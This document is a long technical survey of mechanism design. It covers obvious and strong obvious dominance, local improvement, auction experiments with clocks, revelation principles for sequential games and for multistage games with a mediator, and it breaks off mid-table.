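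The passive clock removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed-bid auction and the open clock. Letting bidders decide live removed another 12% of the difference, which was not statistically significant. Showing them when their rivals left accounted for almost 40% of it.

Only the change from the passive clock to the blind clock makes truth-telling obviously dominant, and it had the smallest effect. Showing rivals' exits had a much larger effect, although a bidder who knows her own value has no use for this information. Showing exits helped significantly only when bidders could still act.

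These percentages describe behaviour after the first three rounds. In the first round, bidders with a live clock came significantly closer to truthful bidding than the others. Passive-clock bidders had not yet seen a clock when they made their first bid, and they caught up after about one round. In the unfamiliar auctions with X, which came later in the session, the live clock gave no such initial advantage.

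### When merging moves makes a choice more obvious

Obvious dominance also assumes that an agent can rely on her own later moves. The following game has only one player, and the numbers are her payoffs.

```
separate                               merged
exits:                   1             picks 1:  1
continues ─┬─ picks 0:   0             picks 0:  0
           └─ picks 2:   2             picks 2:  2
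```

In the tree on the left, "continue, then pick 2" is obviously dominant because it gives her 2, while exiting gives her 1. But if she isn't sure she will choose sensibly later, continuing might leave her with 0.

Pycia and Troyan's *strong obvious dominance* takes this worry into account. Let $h$ be an information set that the strategy reaches, $a^*$ the action it prescribes there and $a'$ any other action. The strategy is strongly obviously dominant if, at every such $h$ and for every such $a'$,

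$$\min_{\sigma_i,\,\sigma_{-i}} u_i\big(g(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}),\theta_i\big)\;\ge\;\max_{\sigma_i',\,\sigma_{-i}'} u_i\big(g(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}'),\theta_i\big).$$

All these plans let play reach $h$, where $\sigma_i$ chooses $a^*$ and $\sigma_i'$ chooses $a'$. Both are otherwise unrestricted, so the worst and best cases cover the agent's own later moves as well as everyone else's.

Continuing fails this test in the tree on the left because its worst outcome is 0, while exiting gives 1. In the merged tree, picking 2 passes because no later move can spoil it. Merging can therefore create strong obvious dominance but never destroy it, because a merged choice fixes more of what the agent will do and leaves less that could go wrong. Dividing one choice into two moves can destroy it. The two trees do not differ in ordinary or obvious dominance.

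The clock auction doesn't satisfy the stricter condition, because a bidder who values the item at 4 and stays in at a price of 2 might later stay in too long and pay 6. A serial dictatorship in which agents take turns does satisfy it, because each agent moves only once and keeps what she takes. Pycia and Troyan also define intermediate conditions, under which an agent relies on her own future moves only up to a planning horizon.

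### Comparing neighbouring plans

Zhang proposes that people may find a dominant strategy by making small changes to their plans. Suppose a second-price auction accepts whole-dollar sealed bids from $0 to $7, and nobody wins if the top two bids are equal. A bidder who values the item at $3.50 then has a dominant bid of $4.

To compare a bid of 4 with a bid of 7, she has to consider three cases, in which the highest rival bid is 4, 5 or 6. To compare 4 with 3, she has to consider only one. The two bids lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is exactly 3, and then 4 wins a profit of $0.50. In general, if her value is $\theta$ and the highest rival bid is $p$, raising her bid from $b$ to $b+1$ changes her payoff by

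$$\begin{cases}\theta-b & \text{if } p=b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each step toward 4 is an improvement, so she ends at 4 wherever she starts if she keeps moving to a better neighbouring bid.

To turn this into a general criterion, the analyst first specifies which plans count as neighbours. One plan *improves* another if it is at least as good whatever the others do and strictly better in some case. A mechanism is *local improvement solvable* if an agent of any type who repeatedly moves to an improving neighbour always ends at a dominant strategy. The condition is harder to satisfy when each plan has fewer neighbours. If all plans are neighbours, it requires only that every type have a dominant strategy.

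Which options count as neighbours can determine the option a player ends up with. In the merged game above, suppose the three options are ordered 1, 0, 2, and only adjacent ones are neighbours. A player who starts at 1 sees that 0 is worse and stops, though she would find 2 if she compared all three.

For rankings, Zhang treats two lists as neighbours if they differ only by swapping two adjacent items. Serial dictatorship, top trading cycles and deferred acceptance are all solvable in this sense, provided that every such swap could change what the agent receives. Otherwise she may get stuck on a suboptimal list. Suppose her true ranking of four items is abcd, but she has written acdb and knows that she is second in a serial dictatorship. Swapping the last two items changes nothing, and both other swaps make her worse off. Yet if the first agent takes a, she will receive c instead of b.

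### Checking a strategy one action at a time

A natural small change to a strategy in a game tree is to replace its action at a single information set. Zhang calls a strategy *action dominant* if its action at each information set it reaches is at least as good as any other action there, for every fixed combination of what the others do and what the agent does at her other information sets. A mechanism is *action-proof* if every type of every agent has an action dominant strategy.

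The four kinds of dominance differ in how they treat the other agents' behaviour and the agent's own later moves.

| | Agent follows the strategy later | Agent may do anything later |
|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | dominance | action dominance |
| Worst case against best case | obvious dominance | strong obvious dominance |

Merging moves can affect only the conditions on the right. In the two-step game, continuing is not action dominant, because a player who would then pick 0 gets a payoff of 0 by continuing and 1 by exiting. She also cannot improve on the plan "exit, but pick 0 if I had continued" by changing a single action, because changing only the first lowers her payoff to 0 and changing only the second has no effect.

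Neither action-proofness nor obvious strategy-proofness implies the other. The two-step game is obviously strategy-proof but not action-proof. The sealed-bid second-price auction is action-proof, because each bidder has only one move, but it is not obviously strategy-proof. A strongly obviously dominant strategy is both action dominant and obviously dominant, but a strategy can be both without being strongly obviously dominant.

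If every action an agent can reach could make a real difference, action-proofness is closely related to local improvement. A strategy is *strictly* action dominant if each of the comparisons is also strict in at least one case. Zhang proves that an agent's type has such a strategy exactly when single-action improvements always lead her to a dominant strategy and any two of her dominant strategies choose the same action at every information set that both reach.

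*Local Dominance* (Catonini and Xue, 2020) also compares actions, but its condition is weaker than action dominance. As Zhang describes the 2026 version, one action weakly dominates another if, for every way of continuing after the second, *some* way of continuing after the first is at least as good whatever the other players do. In the two-step game, continuing weakly dominates exiting because the player can then pick 2.

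Catonini and Xue prove that a strategy is dominant if and only if it chooses a weakly dominant action at every point it reaches. If a strategy is dominant, continuing with it from any such point is at least as good as deviating, so the action it chooses there is weakly dominant. Conversely, suppose the strategy always chooses weakly dominant actions. At a point where another plan first departs from it, some plan that takes the strategy's action is at least as good as that other plan. If this new plan departs from the strategy later, the same argument applies again. Because the tree is finite, the process ends at the strategy itself, which is therefore at least as good as the plan it started from.

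This lets an analyst check dominance action by action, but the agent may still have to think far ahead to find the right continuation. *Local dominance* is meant for agents who can foresee the future only vaguely. Such an agent first compares actions by what may happen if her play ends now. If the game may go on, she only checks that "continuing in the same way" after either action would not reverse the comparison.

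For example, two bidders take turns to raise the price or leave. One of them values the item at 10 and can bid 7 or leave with nothing. If she bids 7 and her rival leaves, she gains 3. If her rival bids again, she can leave at her next turn with nothing, just as if she left now. Bidding 7 is therefore better than leaving, and she can see this without deciding how high she will go. However, bidding 7 is not action dominant, because she might later bid more than 10.

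Local dominance is equivalent to obvious dominance in mechanisms where everyone moves once and simultaneously. In sequential mechanisms, local dominance can be achieved in some cases where obvious dominance cannot. For example, the 2020 version by Catonini and Xue includes a sequential game that implements top trading cycles under a local form of obvious dominance, whereas Li shows that no mechanism can implement that rule in obviously dominant strategies when there are three or more agents with unrestricted preferences.

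### Easy games and hard games

Zhang's pick-a-number game is easy but has no obviously dominant strategy. Two players each choose a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives her own number plus 20 times the other player's. Raising her number by one always earns a player one more, so she should choose 10. But choosing 10 is not obviously dominant, because its worst payoff (10, if the other player chooses 0) is far below the best payoff from choosing 0 (200, if the other player chooses 10).

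Changing the order of moves doesn't help, because Zhang proves that no strategy-proof game tree with the same outcomes and payoffs is obviously strategy-proof. If each player received her own number plus the other's, without the factor of 20, the designer could have them take turns publicly raising their numbers by one, with no restarting after a stop. Suppose both have reached 3. A player who plans to continue to 10 gets at least 10 + 3 = 13, while one who stops gets at most 3 + 10 = 13. Continuing is therefore obviously dominant in this game, although the reason to choose a high number is the same in both games.

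Chess is hard, but if White can force a win, any winning strategy is obviously dominant for White because its worst outcome is a win. Strong obvious dominance excludes chess, since White can still blunder after a good move and might win after a bad one if Black blunders. Local improvement excludes it too. Suppose White's plan contains one mistake and a later one in a position White reaches only by avoiding the first. Correcting only the first may lead White into the second, and correcting only the second changes nothing.

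A Sudoku puzzle passes even the strong test. Suppose the player fills in the cells in a fixed order and earns 1 for the only correct solution and 0 for anything else. A wrong digit guarantees 0, so the correct digit can't do worse, whatever she enters later. But the correct digit is hard to find. If two cells are wrong, correcting either one alone still earns her 0, so comparing solutions that differ in one cell doesn't help her.

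Li had already acknowledged that the theory doesn't explain how an agent finds the right path through a deep game tree. For example, any multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy.

### Why do clocks help?

According to Li, a clock helps because a bidder no longer has to reason separately about each thing her rivals might do. Zhang suggests that a clock also draws attention to the comparison between neighbouring bids. At a price of 3, for example, a bidder chooses between leaving at 3 and staying until 4. The passive clock shows the same steps after the bids are in, which could explain why it helps without changing the game.

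Statistical models of the bids support this. In every format with a clock, including the passive one, a model in which bidders decide at each price whether to go on fits best. In the plain sealed-bid auction, a model in which they evaluate all possible bids at once fits better.

But a passive clock also provides feedback, and its benefits appear only after bidders have watched it, so they may instead be learning from seeing their bids play out. Zhang concedes that the experiment can't separate these explanations. An earlier experiment by Harstad offers some evidence that attention alone doesn't explain the benefits. Bidders marked acceptable prices on a list, which also made them consider one price at a time. They still tended to bid too little, and the list prepared them less well for sealed-bid auctions than a clock did.

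Learning seems the best available explanation for the effect of seeing rivals leave, since exits give a bidder no new reason to change her bid and don't alter the comparison between neighbouring bids. In 2009, Kagel and Levin found a similar effect in a multi-unit auction, where bidders bid closer to their true values when they could see others drop out. This happened even though showing exits weakened the theoretical incentive to bid truthfully, because truthful bidding is only an ex post equilibrium when exits are visible.

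Feedback can't fully explain the difference, however. Participants in Li's one-shot serial dictatorship had no earlier rounds to learn from, yet the difference between taking turns and submitting a ranking was just as large.

Experiments that Bó and Hakimov published in 2024 help separate the other two explanations. In their *pick-an-object* mechanisms, participants choose one item at a time from a menu. Each choice is provisional, and anyone whose choice is rejected picks again from a smaller menu. Choosing from a menu makes the comparison between items more prominent than ranking them does, but picking one's favourite is not obviously dominant because the choice may be rejected. The table shows how often participants played truthfully.

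| | Submit a ranking | Pick from menus | Obviously strategy-proof version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, acyclic priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, cyclic priorities | 35% | 55% | none exists |

Menus significantly increased truthful play in top trading cycles but not in serial dictatorship. Zhang treats the top trading cycles result as partial evidence, because one participant's picks can affect the menus that others see, so truthful play may not be dominant. In serial dictatorship, most of the increase in truthful play came with the obviously strategy-proof version, which is better evidence for Li's theory than the auction experiments provide. But participants did not get better items with the obviously strategy-proof version than with menus, so many of the mistakes it prevented may have been harmless.

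Two further experiments show that neither a better explanation of the rules nor a simpler sequence of questions always works. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas told bidders in a sealed-bid auction that their rivals' bids set a price and that their own bid determined only whether they bought at that price. This description makes it easier to see why truthful bidding is dominant, but bidders did no better than with the usual one. A similar description did help in a median-voting mechanism.

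Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2026) tested a procedure for dividing a good among people who each want a particular amount. The procedure repeatedly asks each person whether she wants to stop or let her share move by another unit. It is obviously strategy-proof, and participants chose the right action more often than when they reported their preferred amount directly. But the group did not reach the intended division more often, because each person had to make several decisions and the mistakes accumulated.

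## For which solution concepts is the order of moves irrelevant?

People respond to the order of moves even when it leaves dominance unchanged. But if agents play as the theory predicts, a designer needs a game tree only if it lets her implement a social choice function that no direct mechanism can. In *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games*, Xiong (2024) identifies the solution concepts for which this can happen. One motivating question is whether a seller could earn more than in Myerson's (1981) revenue-maximising sealed-bid auction by taking bids in several rounds and disclosing some of them along the way.

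### Recording what the agents reveal

Let $E$ be the set of type profiles consistent with what the agents have revealed so far. At the start, $E$ is $\Theta$, the set of all profiles. If the true profile is $\theta$ and the agents follow their strategies, the next move narrows $E$ to a smaller set, $\gamma[E,\theta]$. Xiong calls $\gamma$ the mechanism's *operator*. It divides $E$ into groups, one for each action the moving agent might take, and selects the group that contains $\theta$.

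In the serial dictatorship over a, b and c, for example, the set shrinks from 36 profiles to 12 when agent 1 takes a, and to 6 when agent 2 then takes b.

An operator is *achievable* if applying it repeatedly leads to $\{\theta\}$ for every $\theta$ within some fixed number of steps. The serial dictatorship doesn't meet this condition because six profiles remain, but all six have the outcome (a, b). Xiong therefore also uses a weaker version, which only requires $f$ to be constant on the final set.

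The solution concept comes in as a test. Let $K$ be the set of the others' types that agent $i$ considers possible when she moves. For each $\theta_{-i}$ in $K$, let $T$ be her payoff if she reports her true type $\theta_i$, and $L$ her payoff if she lies and reports $\theta_i'$:

$$T=u_i\big(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big),\qquad L=u_i\big(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big).$$

Honesty passes the test against this lie under the following conditions.

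| Solution concept | Condition |
|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | average of $T$ over $K$ ≥ average of $L$ over $K$ |
| Max-min equilibrium | lowest $T$ ≥ lowest $L$ |
| Ex post version of dominance | $T\ge L$ for each $\theta_{-i}$ in $K$ |
| Obvious dominance | lowest $T$ ≥ highest $L$ |

In a max-min equilibrium, agents judge every option by its worst case. The condition in the third row is a substitute for dominance, which Xiong could not express as a test of this kind because dominance in a tree also depends on plans that don't match any type's honest play. The substitute covers only lies in which an agent imitates another type while the others play honestly, so dominance implies it.

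An operator is *consistent* with a solution concept if types stay together for as long as one of them fails the test against the other. At each point where agent $i$ moves,

$$\text{if } \theta_i \text{ fails the test against } \theta_i',\ \text{then } \theta_i'\in\gamma_i[E,\theta],$$

where $\gamma_i[E,\theta]$ is the set of agent $i$'s types that remain possible after the move. In other words, the designer may not yet ask an agent to distinguish her true type from one she might rather report.

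Xiong's revelation principle then covers all these tests at once. A social choice function is implementable exactly when some pruned mechanism with perfect recall has an operator that is consistent and ends in a set on which $f$ is constant. In the special case of the direct mechanism, the operator goes from $\Theta$ to $\{\theta\}$ in one step. No two types stay together, so consistency requires honesty to pass every test with $K=\Theta_{-i}$, which gives the usual incentive constraints.

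### Adding up the cases

A solution concept is *additive* if honesty passes its test on a whole set of cases whenever the set can be divided into parts and honesty passes on each part. For example, suppose an agent will learn which of two situations she is in before she answers. If honesty passes in each situation separately, additivity implies that it also passes for the two together.

| | Honesty | Lie |
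|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Situation 2 | 2 | 1 |

Honesty is better in each situation under any of the four tests. If she has to answer without knowing the situation, honesty still has the higher average and the higher minimum, and is still better case by case. But the worst payoff from honesty is now 2, while the best payoff from lying is 4, so honesty fails obvious dominance, the only one of the four tests that isn't additive.

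For an additive concept, anything the designer can implement in a tree with perfect recall can also be implemented in the direct mechanism. Suppose an agent considers reporting a false type while the others are honest. Each profile of the others' types gives two paths of play, one for the agent's true type and one for the false type. We can group these profiles by the agent's information set where the two paths part, with one more group for profiles where they never part. In each group where the paths part, honesty satisfies the concept's incentive condition because the operator is consistent. In the remaining group, it does so because the lie doesn't change the outcome. By additivity, honesty then satisfies the condition on all of $\Theta_{-i}$, which is what the direct mechanism requires.

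The proof also requires that the result of the test depend only on what the agent knows about the others, and that honesty pass the test whenever the outcome is already settled. All four tests have both properties.

If bidders have private values and perfect recall, and the number of rounds is bounded, the seller can't improve on Myerson's auction by taking bids in rounds. Whatever she earns in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a multi-round auction, she can also earn by asking all bidders for their values at once.

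The designer still can't rearrange a working auction as she likes. Under the theorem, if some tree works, the direct mechanism works too. The converse holds only because the direct mechanism is itself a (very short) tree. A particular tree can still fail, as the reversed serial dictatorship did under dominance and the leaked first-price auction did under Bayesian equilibrium. A tree can also have bad equilibria alongside the honest one, and Whitmeyer showed that the revelation principle depends on the designer getting the equilibrium she prefers. According to *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, asking agents for their preferences one after another can produce equilibria in which some of them strictly prefer to lie, even when the rule is strategy-proof. This happens when an agent expects that an honest report would give a false impression of what she privately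 knows about the others' preferences.

### Why memory matters

Xiong states the equivalence for perfect Bayesian and max-min equilibrium only for games with perfect recall. An example shows how it can fail without perfect recall in the Bayesian case. Agent 2 has type A, B or C, each equally likely, and reveals it to the designer. The designer asks agent 1 which of two possible types she has, and the number of times he asks depends on agent 2's type. Only one of agent 1's types cares about the outcome, and agent 2 doesn't care about it.

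| Agent 2's type | Where agent 1 has to answer | What she gains by lying |
|---|---|---|
| A | information set I | 3 |
| B | information set II | 3 |
| C | I and then II | −4 |

At set II, agent 1 no longer remembers whether she has answered before. Lying in only one of her two answers after C also lowers her payoff by 4.

At set I, she thinks A and C are equally likely. Lying would gain her 3 in A and lose her 4 in C, so honesty is optimal. The same is true at set II, with B in place of A. But in the direct mechanism she answers once for all three cases, and lying gains her 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 in total, or 2/3 on average. The loss in C counts at both information sets in the tree but only once in the direct mechanism. With perfect recall, the groups in the proof can't overlap, so this double counting can't occur.

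This gap does not arise for dominance, which requires honesty to be at least as good in case A alone, but honesty is worse there. The standard proof of the revelation principle compares whole plans one case at a time and uses no assumption about memory, so the equivalence holds for dominance without this condition.

An earlier draft by Xiong based this result on a lemma that let the designer make every move public. The lemma can't be right for dominance. *Two-way Greedy* (2020), citing Mackenzie, points out that dominance in a round table mechanism is equivalent to obvious dominance, so the lemma would have made every strategy-proof function obviously strategy-proof. The revised version uses the ex post test instead.

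### A single candidate for obvious dominance

With the gradual revelation principle of *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, the designer still has to search a class of mechanisms. Xiong replaces this search with a single procedure that the designer can run directly on the social choice function.

The procedure works for *monotonic* concepts. A concept is monotonic if honesty that fails its test still fails when the agent considers more cases possible. Obvious dominance is monotonic because extra cases can only lower the worst payoff from honesty and raise the best payoff from lying. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is not monotonic, as the first-price auction showed, because honesty can be best on average even if it fails for most individual reports by the other bidder.

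The *canonical operator* separates as many types as the solution concept allows at each step. For obvious dominance, it works as follows.

1. Take the set $E$ of profiles that are still possible. For each agent, link two of her types if either one fails the test against the other.
2. Put types in the same group if a chain of links connects them.
3. Find the group that contains each agent's true type, and discard her other types.
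4. Repeat with the smaller set.

A social choice function is obviously strategy-proof if and only if this process ends in full revelation for every type profile.

At a given $E$, no consistent mechanism can separate types that the canonical operator leaves together. Such a mechanism must keep linked types together, and therefore also types connected by a chain of links, because each type takes only one action. By monotonicity, a smaller $E$ has fewer links, so at every later step the canonical operator has still separated at least as much as any other consistent mechanism. If any consistent mechanism reaches the end, the canonical operator does too.

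Conversely, if the process ends in full revelation, the designer can turn it into a mechanism by publicly asking the agents, one at a time, which group they belong to. An agent who hears the earlier answers has fewer cases to consider, so answering honestly still satisfies the incentive condition.

With majority voting between two candidates and three voters, the process stalls immediately, because everybody's two types are linked from the start.

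### A second-price auction with three values

Two bidders each value an item at 1, 2 or 3. The higher report wins, bidder 1 wins ties, and the winner pays the other's report. At the start all nine profiles are possible, and an honest bidder never earns less than 0. The table shows the most each bidder can get by lying.

| | Reports 1 | Reports 2 | Reports 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1, value 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
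| Bidder 1, value 2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Bidder 1, value 3 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Bidder 2, value 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Bidder 2, value 2 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Bidder 2, value 3 | 0 | 2 | – |

The worst payoff from honesty is 0 in every row, so each positive number links two types. All three of bidder 1's types are linked, because she wins ties and so might win the item at a price of 1 even with a report of 1. She therefore can't reveal anything yet. Bidder 2 can never win with a report of 1, so only her values 2 and 3 are linked, and she can begin by saying whether her value is 1.

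If it is, bidder 1 wins and pays 1 whatever her own value is, so she can safely reveal the rest. If bidder 2's value is higher, bidder 1 would now certainly lose if she reported 1. That removes the link between 1 and her other two values, and it is her turn to say whether her value is 1. The process continues in the same way.

| Bidder 1's possible values | Bidder 2's possible values | What one of them can now reveal |
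|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | bidder 2: whether her value is 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | bidder 1: whether her value is 1 |
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | bidder 2: whether her value is 2 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | bidder 1: whether her value is 2 |

The outcome is already determined on every path omitted from the table. The process therefore ends in full revelation after at most four steps, and the rule is obviously strategy-proof. The procedure produces the ascending auction, with bidder 2 answering first at each price.

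Strong obvious dominance is monotonic too, but its test also covers the agent's own later moves, so the worst case depends on which types are still grouped with hers. The designer has to recompute the links each time a group grows. In this auction, bidder 2 can still make the first distinction. But suppose bidder 1's value is 2 and she says it is more than 1. She might later claim a value of 3 and pay 3, for a loss of 1, whereas claiming a value of 1 would have given her 0. This links her values 1 and 2, and 2 and 3 were already linked. Bidder 2's values 2 and 3 are linked as well, so nobody can reveal anything more. Every mechanism for this rule, including the ascending auction, therefore fails this stricter condition.

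If the process reaches a set of profiles that it can't divide, that set proves that the rule is not obviously strategy-proof. In *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2021), Golowich and Li use such sets to measure how hard it is to decide whether a rule is obviously strategy-proof. They show that a computer can quickly verify that a given set can't be divided, although finding one may be hard. The decision problem is co-NP-complete when the rule is given as a compact description instead of a full table. Ordinary strategy-proofness is already hard to check in the same sense, so the freedom to choose a tree adds little to the difficulty.

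### Manipulations that are not obvious

Obvious dominance isn't additive because it compares the worst case of one option with the best case of another. In 2020 Troyan and Morrill proposed a much weaker condition for direct mechanisms, which compares worst with worst and best with best. A direct mechanism is *not obviously manipulable* if, for every type and every lie,

$$\min T\ge\min L\quad\text{and}\quad\max T\ge\max L,$$

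where the extremes run over all reports by the others. The condition tolerates some profitable lies as long as they are hard to spot. Troyan and Morrill proved, as *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022) recounts, that the lies it forbids are exactly those that Li's cognitively limited agents, who can't reason case by case, are able to recognise.

The third-price auction satisfies this condition. A bidder who values the item at 4 gets between 0 and 4 by bidding 4. Bidding 6 is sometimes better, but its best case is also 4, and its worst case is losing money. A first-price auction is obviously manipulable, because an honest bid always earns 0 and a lower one might earn more.

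Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2023), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Extensive-Form Mechanisms*, extend the condition to trees in which the designer sets the payments and questions one agent at a time. At each question, the agent compares the best and worst outcomes that can still follow an honest answer with those that can still follow a false one. Troyan and Morrill had left open whether such trees can implement more than direct mechanisms. Archbold and colleagues prove that, in two settings, these trees can't.

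In one setting, each agent's type is a number, and she values an allocation at that number times the amount she receives. Suitable payments exist if and only if the allocation rule is *overlapping*. This means that at every question, for each of the agent's types, one can pick an amount she might receive, so that higher types get at least as much as lower types. For example, if type 1 may receive 0 or 5 units and type 2 always receives 2, one can pick 0 and 2. (Strategy-proofness would rule out this allocation, because type 2 sometimes receives less than type 1 would when the other agents make the same reports.) If the designer asks an agent to separate her types earlier, more amounts are still possible at that point, so the old choice remains available. The designer can therefore move all of an agent's questions to the start and merge them into one.

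The other setting has two agents, one of whom has only two possible types. That agent makes at most one real choice on any path, so the tree cannot do better than the direct mechanism.

Archbold and colleagues leave other domains open and ask whether trees might also help with goals such as fairness. Additivity suggests a general answer. The comparison of worst cases, which is the max-min test, is additive. The comparison of best cases is additive too, because if honesty has at least as high a maximum in every group of cases, it does so overall. The earlier proof then applies to any domain with private values and leaves the tree's outcomes and payments unchanged, as long as each agent answers all questions as if she had one particular type. Archbold and colleagues argue that this restriction loses no generality. If so, a tree can't produce a fairer allocation than the direct mechanism. It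 may still be easier to use, for instance when people divide a cake and their preferences over its parts are too complicated to write down in full.

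## Does the revelation principle hold when players also take hidden actions?

So far the agents have only supplied information and the designer has carried out the outcome, but often she can't. A manager can ask employees what they know and advise them what to do, but the employees do the work, perhaps unobserved. The revelation principle then has to cover advice as well as reports. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) prove in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* that it does so for Nash equilibrium but not for sequential equilibrium. With one extra message, the designer can make the principle hold for sequential equilibrium too.

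### Games with a mediator

A *multistage game* lasts a fixed number of periods. A *mediator*, a neutral party, receives reports from the players and sends them private messages. The players communicate only with him, never with each other. Each period has four steps:

1. Every player privately observes a signal, whose distribution may depend on all earlier signals and actions.
2. Every player sends the mediator a report.
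3. The mediator sends every player a message.
4. Every player takes an action, which nobody else need see.

A signal may be a player's type or evidence of what someone else did. The mediator can also observe signals and take actions himself, such as allocating an item. He has no preferences over outcomes, so he can commit to any rule.

The signals, actions and payoffs are fixed, but the designer chooses the *communication system*, the reports and messages that people can send. An outcome here is a probability distribution over signals and actions. It is implementable under a solution concept if some communication system has an equilibrium that produces it.

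Under *direct communication*, a player reports her latest action and her new signal, and the mediator recommends an action to her. An equilibrium is *canonical* if every player who has never lied to the mediator reports honestly and follows his recommendations, even those he sent by mistake. If she disobeys a recommendation, she must admit it in her next report.

With a single period, Myerson's 1982 version of the revelation principle reduces the problem to one family of inequalities. Let $\theta_i$ be player $i$'s signal and let $a$ be the recommended actions, which depend on everybody's reports. Honesty and obedience form an equilibrium if

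$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(a,\theta)\,\big|\,\theta_i,\text{ report }\theta_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_i\big((\delta(a_i),a_{-i}),\theta\big)\,\big|\,\theta_i,\text{ report }\theta_i'\big]$$

for every player $i$, every true signal $\theta_i$, every report $\theta_i'$ and every function $\delta$ that replaces recommended actions with other actions. The inequality covers lying and disobeying together because a player may gain from the combination even if neither pays on its own. A firm might exaggerate its costs to get a larger subsidy, for example, and then skip the investment that the subsidy was meant to fund.

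### Why the principle holds for Nash equilibrium

Forges proved in 1986 that the revelation principle holds for Nash equilibrium in multistage games. A Nash equilibrium of a game with a mediator is called a *communication equilibrium*. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) points out that although players always send honest messages in such an equilibrium, it must ensure that no player can gain by sending any other message, including a false or empty one.

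The proof starts from a Nash equilibrium under an arbitrary communication system and gives each player an imaginary assistant who deals with the mediator for her.

1. The player tells her assistant her new signal and her latest action.
2. The assistant sends the mediator the report that her equilibrium strategy prescribes.
3. The mediator replies as he did before.
4. The assistant works out which action her strategy prescribes after that reply, and recommends it to her.

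We can now treat the mediator and all the assistants as a single new mediator. The players communicate with him directly, and honest, obedient play leads to the original outcome. The rest follows the earlier proof for game trees, except that the players now take the last step themselves. A player who lies or disobeys does only what she could already have done, without gain, in the original game.

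But Nash equilibrium puts almost no restriction on what players do after unexpected events. So if the mediator needs one player to punish another's deviation, that player can threaten a punishment she would not be willing to carry out.

Myerson addressed this in 1986 with *sequential communication equilibrium*, a solution concept for direct communication in which honesty and obedience must remain optimal after unexpected events. As in sequential equilibrium, beliefs come from small mistakes, but Myerson allowed more kinds of mistakes. According to an earlier draft of *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019), Myerson discussed why direct communication should be enough but did not state a formal theorem. It also remained open whether his results carried over to sequential equilibrium.

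### A punishment that player 2 can't justify

The counterexample by Sugaya and Wolitzky has two players, a mediator and three periods.

- In period 1, player 1 chooses A, B or C.
- In period 2, player 1 observes a signal, n or p, each with probability 1/2. The mediator then chooses A or B.
- In period 3, the mediator and player 2 learn whether the mediator's choice differs from player 1's. Player 2 then chooses N (don't punish) or P (punish).

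Player 1 gets 1 if her choice differs from the mediator's, loses 1 if player 2 punishes her, and loses 3 if she chooses C. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing, unless player 1 chose C and the signal was p. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 chooses N | Player 2 chooses P |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 matches the mediator | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Player 1 chooses the other of A and B | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
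| Player 1 chooses C, signal n | −2, 0 | −3, −1 |
| Player 1 chooses C, signal p | −2, 0 | −3, 0 |

C is strictly dominated for player 1, because it gives her at most −2 while A and B never give her less than −1.

The designer wants player 1 and the mediator both to choose A half the time and both to choose B half the time, with no punishment. A canonical Nash equilibrium achieves this. The mediator recommends A or B at random and makes the same choice himself. If he learns of a mismatch, he tells player 2 to punish. Player 1 would gain 1 from a mismatch and lose 1 from the punishment, so she gains nothing by disobeying.

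In a sequential equilibrium, player 2 must also be willing to punish after a mismatch. Let $q$ be the probability she assigns to the case where player 1 chose C and the signal was p. Punishing gives her $-(1-q)$ and not punishing gives her 0, so she will punish only if $q=1$.

No canonical sequential equilibrium can make her that confident. Player 1 would never obey a recommendation to play C, so the mediator can't send one, even by mistake. Player 1 may still play C by mistake after the mediator recommends A or B. She has not lied, so she must now report C and her signal honestly. Nobody else observes the signal, so the probability of punishment depends on her report. If reporting p made punishment more likely than reporting n, she would always report n. Honesty therefore requires the same probability of punishment, $\pi$, after both reports.

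This probability can't be zero. Otherwise player 1 could choose A or B at random and then report that she had played C. She would mismatch the mediator half the time and never be punished, which would give her 1/2 on average instead of 0. (Player 2 never punishes after a match, because a match proves that player 1 didn't play C.)

Let $\varepsilon$ be the small probability that player 1 plays C by mistake, and let $r$ be the probability that player 2 hears of a mismatch and is told to punish although player 1 chose A or B. As the mistakes become rarer, player 2's belief approaches the limit of

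$$q=\frac{\tfrac12\,\varepsilon\pi}{\tfrac12\,\varepsilon\pi+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon\pi+r}\;\le\;\frac12.$$

The advice to punish gives her no information about the signal, so even if she is sure that player 1 played C, she can't believe that p is more likely than n. Punishing would lower her expected payoff by at least 1/2, so she ignores the advice. Player 1 then faces no punishment for a mismatch, and the outcome the designer wants is not an equilibrium.

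### A promise to ignore the report

The mediator can learn whether punishment is justified only from player 1, and she has no reason to tell him if he will use her answer against her. Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this problem by adding a message, a "free pass", that the mediator sends to player 1 only by mistake. If she receives it, she knows that player 2 will not punish her, whatever she does or reports.

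Sequential equilibrium lets us choose the probability of each mistake, as long as all these probabilities tend to zero. Suppose the mediator sends the free pass with probability $1/k$, where $k$ is large. The table shows the results.

| | After a recommendation of A or B | After the free pass |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | obeys, but takes each other action with probability $1/k^4$ | chooses A or B at random, but plays C with probability $1/k$ |
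| Mediator's own choice | the same as his recommendation | A or B at random |
| Advice to player 2 | P after a mismatch, N otherwise | N, but with probability $1/k$ he breaks his promise and advises P if player 1 reports C and p |

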